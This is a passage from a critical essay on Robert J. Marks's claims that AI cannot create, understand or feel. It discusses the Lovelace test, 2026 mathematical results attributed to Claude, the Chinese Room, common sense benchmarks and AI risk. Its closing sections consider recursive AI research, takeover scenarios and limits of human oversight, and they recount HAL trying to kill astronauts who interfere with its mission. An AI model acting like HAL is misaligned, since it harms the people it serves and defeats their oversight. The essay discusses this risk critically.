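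This challenges the book's argument in a way that the Go move didn't. Marks's examples of creativity include Newton's laws and Schrödinger's equation, which he describes as new algorithms that originated in human minds, and he says that "algorithms themselves cannot be creative". But Claude runs on algorithms, and it produced a new one. Marks also writes that being creative means rejecting consensus, as Einstein did when he abandoned the ether, and that AI can't go beyond its data. Claude's algorithm, however, contradicts a hypothesis that researchers had widely relied on.

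Neither version of the Lovelace test settles the matter. Researchers can explain the algorithm without knowing how Claude arrived at it. The algorithm lies outside Claude's programming if the intended task was to predict text, but not if it was to solve hard problems.

### The standard Marks set in 2026

Marks later said that the Lovelace test was becoming difficult to apply, because before calling a chatbot's answer creative, one would have to check that it wasn't somewhere in the chatbot's enormous training text. He was speaking to the computer engineer Georgios Mappouras in *Irreducible Intelligence* (2026), a Mind Matters News recording that Intelligent Design the Future carried on 4 March 2026. Marks was the host, and McDiarmid only read the introduction.

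Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty because nobody has written down their answers. Marks mentioned the twin prime conjecture, the Collatz conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, and said that solving any of them would be "indisputable proof that AI was creative".

Less than nine months later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean code (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The proof is correct, but nobody can yet fully explain it, let alone how Claude contributed to it.

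Marks could object that AI didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis alone. By his own account, Claude's human collaborator directed the search, beginning with an easier setting and then moving to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts that Claude then made a crucial suggestion near the end. This is a reasonable objection to treating the Riemann proof as Claude's own work, but it doesn't apply to the core of the 3-SAT algorithm. Marks didn't list 3-SAT, but he offered his list as examples of open problems. His reason for choosing them applies equally well to 3-SAT, so AI has been creative by the standard he set in March.

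In the same conversation, Mappouras proposed his own test. He would give a system some abilities and some information it doesn't yet know how to use, allow no further help, and see whether it gains a new ability it can reuse. He had found that AI could describe the hands of a clock at half past six but drew them in the wrong position. He saw no path to a machine that would pass his test. The 3-SAT result looks like a counterexample to that forecast too, although nobody ran it as a controlled version of the test.

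### Who gets the credit

Marks could reply that the creativity belongs to the programmers. He points out that a programmer with unlimited time could carry out any program with pencil and paper, and concludes that "all creativity comes from the programmer". But if Anthropic's engineers had worked through Fable's calculations by hand, they would have written down the counterexample at the end without having known it at the start. The idea wasn't theirs, though they deserve credit for building a system that could find it, as a teacher deserves credit for a gifted student.

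Marks could also reply that Fable and Claude merely recombined known ideas from their training data, since he writes that AI can only interpolate between the examples it has seen. They certainly used known mathematics, but so did Newton, and Marks told Mappouras that Newton was creative because he added something that wasn't in the books he had read. The Jacobian counterexample and the 3-SAT algorithm weren't in the published literature either.

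Marks considers a similar worry about people. Archimedes is supposed to have discovered in the bath how to measure the volume of a crown, but perhaps his brain had only connected a problem with an experience. Marks answers with Jay Richards's argument that if all creativity worked this way, we would soon run out of ideas to connect. Richards underestimates how many combinations there are. Each new combination can become an ingredient in others, so a finite stock of ideas need not run out.

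A strict version of the training-data objection would also count against some of Marks's own examples. McCartney woke up with the tune of "Yesterday" in his head and, unsure whether he had composed it or remembered it, spent about a month asking people in the music business whether they had heard it. Marks counts the song as a flash of genius because nobody recognised the tune, even though no one had checked it against everything McCartney had ever heard.

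Even Bringsjord, who devised the Lovelace test and wrote an endorsement for Marks's book, would accept evidence of this kind. When Marks asked him what would convince him that a machine had passed, he said he would take notice of "a novel that's of the right sort", according to Mind Matters (2020). He would then check that nobody had stored the novel or its passages in advance. This standard is demanding but reasonable, and a human novelist could meet it.

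### Creative by definition

Marks can avoid all these cases by defining creativity as non-algorithmic, as he does in the book. His centre's article "Why Human Creativity Is Not Computable", based on his interview with the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, makes the more general claim that whatever people reduce to a formula is by definition no longer creative. Mind Matters compares this to the paradox of the smallest uninteresting number. If some whole numbers are uninteresting, one of them must be the smallest, but that makes it interesting.

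This argument is right about methods that people already have. Applying them is routine, and a student who solves an equation with a standard formula isn't being creative. But a system can follow exact rules at one level and still produce something that no known method would have led to. Claude runs on formulas, yet nobody had a formula for finding a fast 3-SAT algorithm.

If the claim also covers whatever produces the work, no evidence could count against it. Any discovery made by a program would be uncreative, however original, because the program is an algorithm. By the same rule, if neuroscientists found an algorithm behind Newton's thinking, we would have to conclude that Newton had never been creative. It would be more sensible to conclude that creativity can be algorithmic.

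Mappouras raised this problem with Marks. He saw no path to a creative machine, but he wanted a test that could detect one, because otherwise critics could say that his definition made success impossible. Marks replied, "Okay, that's fair enough." Later in the conversation, Marks said that AI's inability to create was evidence, though not proof, that the mind is more than the brain. That inability can be evidence only if AI could in principle have been creative. If machines can't create only because of how creativity is defined, their inability is not evidence about the mind, and if the claim is about what machines can do, the results of 2026 count against it.

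## Understanding, conscious experience and the risk from AI

Mathematicians can check whether a program has proved something new, but Marks thinks no such check could show that the program understood its proof. His main reason is John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which Marks has described to at least four interviewers: Robert Crowther and Casey Luskin on ID the Future, the radio host Bill Meyer, and Wesley J. Smith.

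### The Chinese Room

In the version of the Chinese Room that Marks gave Luskin on ID the Future, Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room full of file cabinets. Someone slips a question in Chinese through the door. Searle searches the cabinets until he finds a card with the same characters, copies the answer below them and passes it back. People outside think he is fluent, but he has only followed a procedure. Marks called IBM's Watson a "humongous" Chinese Room.

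This version is simpler than Searle's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's man has boxes of symbols and a book of instructions for manipulating them, which is to say a program. The difference matters for language models, which don't look up ready-made answers and can respond to questions that nobody has asked before. Searle's version still covers them, because the book could contain any program at all. The argument runs as follows:

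1. If running the right program is enough for understanding, then there is a program that would make anything that ran it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore running a program is not enough for understanding.

Even if this argument succeeds, it supports less than Marks claims. Searle assumes that the program answers every question as well as a Chinese speaker would, so he sets no limit on what computers can do. Nothing in the room is non-computable in Turing's sense. Searle also believed that brains are machines that think and that their biology produces understanding, whereas Marks believes that the mind is more than the brain.

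### The systems reply and the robot reply

The most common response, the systems reply, concedes that the man doesn't understand Chinese but holds that he is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer. Philosophers such as Ned Block and Daniel Dennett have argued that the whole system, including the instructions and the records, does understand. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and records, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Searle argued that he would then be the whole system and still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

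That answer assumes that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in his head does. The philosopher David Cole disputes this. If somebody asked in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply wouldn't describe Searle's breakfast or draw on his memories. Cole argues that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a second mind, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence about that mind. Penrose, whom Marks counts as an ally, finds such disembodied understanding very implausible. He may be right, but Marks needs more than implausibility to say that computers will *never* understand.

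Marks's research on swarms gives some support to the systems reply. In the book, he describes small robots wandering over a floor scattered with sweets. Each robot picks up a sweet when it bumps into one and puts it down when it bumps into another. No robot knows about piles, but together they gather the sweets into piles. Marks says that the understanding belongs to the programmer. He then describes lung cells similarly, as unaware of what the organ is doing. Neurons fit that description too, yet people whose brains are made of them can understand Chinese. The ignorance of the parts therefore doesn't settle whether the whole understands, and the swarm and the room may still understand nothing.

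Supporters of the robot reply agree with Searle that a computer shut in a room doesn't understand language, but they think one with a body might. People learn what a hamburger is by seeing, making and eating hamburgers. A computer with cameras, microphones and arms might attach meanings to words in the same way. Searle replied in his 1980 paper, "Minds, Brains, and Programs", that a camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man could sit inside the robot's head, receiving symbols from the camera and sending out symbols that moved the arms. If nobody told him what the symbols were for, he would still understand nothing.

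But a brain also receives only electrical signals from the eyes, and people still learn what hamburgers are. Marks himself quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that a machine exposed only to language can't come to understand the world. That is an objection to training on text alone, and it leaves open what a machine could learn from images or from moving around.

### Looking inside a language model

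Searle imagined what a man would notice while running a program, but researchers can now examine some of what happens inside one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximation of the model that is easier to interpret, made of "features", which are patterns of activity that tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. They traced how the features influenced one another, then altered features in the original model to see whether its answers changed as predicted.

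When the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. In another test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was about a carrot and ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which it then wrote to end with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

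The model combined two facts to reach an answer, and it chose a word in advance and built a sentence towards it. A man copying answers from file cards wouldn't do either. If understanding Texas means being able to connect it with Dallas and Austin and use the connections, then the model has some understanding of Texas. Searle would have called all this more symbol manipulation, and no experiment of this kind could refute him, because he allows the program to be as sophisticated as anyone likes. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

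The results provide much less evidence about experience. Finding a feature for pain would show that the model represents pain, as a medical textbook does, but not that it feels pain. Asking the model about its feelings wouldn't help much either, because its descriptions of its own processing can be wrong. When it added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

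### Common sense

Marks has been less certain about common sense than about understanding. He told Luskin that he wasn't sure whether it was algorithmic, and in his 2022 book he wrote that it "may be". Later that year, in Mind Matters News' *Can a Computer Be a Person?*, he told Smith he was starting to believe that common sense might be non-computable too. The podcast carried that conversation in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of the month.

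One of his tests is the Winograd schema, a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve at once, such as "I can't cut that tree down with that axe. It is too small." Here "it" refers to the axe, but if we change "small" to "thick", "it" refers to the tree. Marks wrote that programs did little better than a coin toss at Winograd schema competitions. He acknowledged that newer programs scored above 90% on some collections of schemas. Following Mitchell, he discounted those scores because a program can sometimes pick the right answer just from words that often occur together, such as "sports car" and "fast".

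Researchers had already tried to remove such clues. In 2019 Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues published WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems, and a method for filtering out any that a program could solve by association. People get about 94% right. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that its model GPT-4 got 87.5%. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, GPT-4 scored 95.3%, about the same as people.

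Filtering can't remove every clue, and a model may have seen some of the questions during training. But Marks also predicted that AI "will never figure that out" when given headlines such as "Helicopter powered by human flies". Today's chatbots can easily explain both readings. They still make silly mistakes, so this doesn't prove that all of common sense is algorithmic, but the evidence since 2022 counts against the view Marks was moving towards.

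As a fallback, the book argues that AI might simulate common sense without understanding why its decisions make sense, which repeats the Chinese Room argument. This lets Marks keep his claim about understanding, but he concedes that machines might behave just as sensibly as people.

### The taste of a lemon

Marks makes another argument, based on qualia. You could describe a lemon's chemicals and the act of biting into it to a man born without taste or smell, but the description wouldn't give him the experience of the sour taste. Marks concludes that nobody could write a program that has the experience either. He makes the same point with his broken wrist. He had heard that having a bone set was painful, but feeling a doctor do it was quite different.

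The example shows that describing a taste isn't the same as experiencing it, but it doesn't follow that a machine couldn't experience one. The man lacks working senses of taste and smell, and no description can give him those. A surgeon who repaired them could let him taste lemon without being able to describe the taste, and parents can have a child who tastes lemon without having to describe it. Engineers might likewise build a machine that has experiences without first writing those experiences as code.

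Someone might build a machine that did everything a person does but felt nothing. Marks told Smith that an artificial nose can detect lemon but doesn't experience it. Few people would disagree, but there is no agreed test for experience that could confirm this, or show that a machine does feel something.

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Marks objected that workers had written thousands of its training responses under instructions to make them sensible, specific and interesting, and that someone had edited the published conversation to make it more readable. These are good reasons not to trust a chatbot's claim to be sentient. They apply equally to a chatbot's claim to feel nothing, because companies can also train a model to deny having feelings.

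Inspecting the machinery doesn't settle the question either. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a visitor to an enlarged brain would see only squirts of neurotransmitters, even though brains do have experiences.

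Smith suggested to Marks that feelings need a body, since fear comes with a rush of adrenaline, and Marks replied, "Absolutely." This may be a better argument than the one about the lemon, but it has little to do with computability. If feelings depend on the chemistry of a living body, computers lack them because they aren't alive, and an artificial organism might have them.

### Neither destruction nor salvation

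According to the title of Luskin's interview, AI will neither destroy the world nor save it. Marks rejected a scenario he attributed to the physicist Stephen Hawking, in which AI writes ever better AI until people become the computers' pets. His reason was again that computers lack creativity.

Marks said little to Luskin about salvation. In the book he rejects the hope that people could live forever by copying their minds into computers, because only the computable part of a person could be copied. He does expect AI to bring ordinary benefits. He told the Beatrice Institute on its podcast that some people would lose their jobs to AI, but that it would also create new kinds of work and its overall effect would be "incredibly positive".

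Marks also accepts that AI is dangerous, as electricity is. He told Luskin that one of the greatest dangers was AI doing something unexpected. His examples ranged from Alexa failing to find a doo-wop song to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian. According to the book, the car detected the woman six seconds before impact but did not determine that it needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before. Marks adds that the number of unforeseen situations grows exponentially with a system's complexity. He expects that someone, probably a legislature, will eventually require AI to do what its designers intended and nothing more.

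This is hard to reconcile with the looser version of the Lovelace test, under which a program is creative if it does something its programmer didn't intend. Marks says no program has ever passed, but Uber's engineers didn't intend their car to hit anyone. He could reply that the engineers could explain the accident afterwards, so the car fails the stricter version. But then a machine can lack creativity and still do dangerous things nobody intended.

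### AI that helps to build AI

In a 2022 interview with Bill Meyer, which Mind Matters later reproduced, Marks said that AI writing better AI is "never going to happen". He joked that engineers write AI in programming languages, while AGI exists mostly in PowerPoint slides and news releases.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, provides measurements to compare with this prediction. It examines how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents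 ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest daily bills at $23,000 and notes that OpenAI still considers people central to the work.

Watching a training run is fairly routine, so Marks could say that these agents are assistants and not inventors. He could still be right that there will be no runaway, because the figures don't show AI developing a better model from start to finish without people, let alone repeatedly, but AI already does part of that work.

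His argument also has a gap that doesn't depend on these numbers. He told Smith that programs can write other programs, but not ones that go "beyond the intent of the original programmer". AI companies now intend their programs to help produce better AI. A program that did this would stay within their intent, so it wouldn't be creative by Marks's definition, but it would still have helped produce better AI.

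Some of the people building these systems take the possibility of a runaway seriously. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has reprinted a joint statement by leading figures at several companies, including the chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It says the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and it asks the US government to support an international effort to control the pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also called for mandatory safety rules. Marks thinks companies exaggerate what AI can do to promote it, and these forecasts do come from people with a stake in the technology. But a desire to boost sales doesn't easily explain why they would ask for rules that would restrict them too.

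### Harm without feeling

A machine can do harm without understanding or feeling anything, because the damage it can do depends on its abilities. Marks's own examples show this. He describes the Harpy, an Israeli missile that circles over a battlefield until it detects radar, then follows the beam and destroys its source without a human giving the order. Likewise, if the Chinese Room can write as well as a native speaker without understanding anything, it can also write a convincing fraudulent letter.

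Marks's best answer is that his case against a takeover rests on creativity, which is an ability, rather than on feeling. A machine that can't invent anything can only carry out what people have put into it. He told Smith that if AI does evil, the cause will be carelessness or an evil person, not a machine takeover like those in the *Terminator* films. This view has the practical advantage of keeping responsibility with people, who can be held to account. It also supports the measures Marks recommends: testing systems in the real world, making companies answer for what their AI does, and keeping a human in the loop wherever possible.

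However, the answer depends on a limit to creativity, and the mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against that limit. Marks also uses "carelessness" broadly. He discusses HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which tries to kill the astronauts because they are interfering with its mission. He says HAL hadn't gone rogue, because the fault lay with a programmer who failed to specify that people mattered more than the mission. Many people who worry about AI fear this kind of failure, in which a capable machine pursues the goal it was given in a way its designers didn't foresee. They can agree with Marks about who would be to blame and still think the danger is real.

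His main safeguard, a human who can step in, has a mixed record. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were coming, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The Uber car also had a human backup, but she was watching a video. Marks argues in the book that some weapons must act without human approval, because nobody could respond fast enough to many supersonic missiles. AI research could have the same problem if agents produce code and experiments faster than people can check them.
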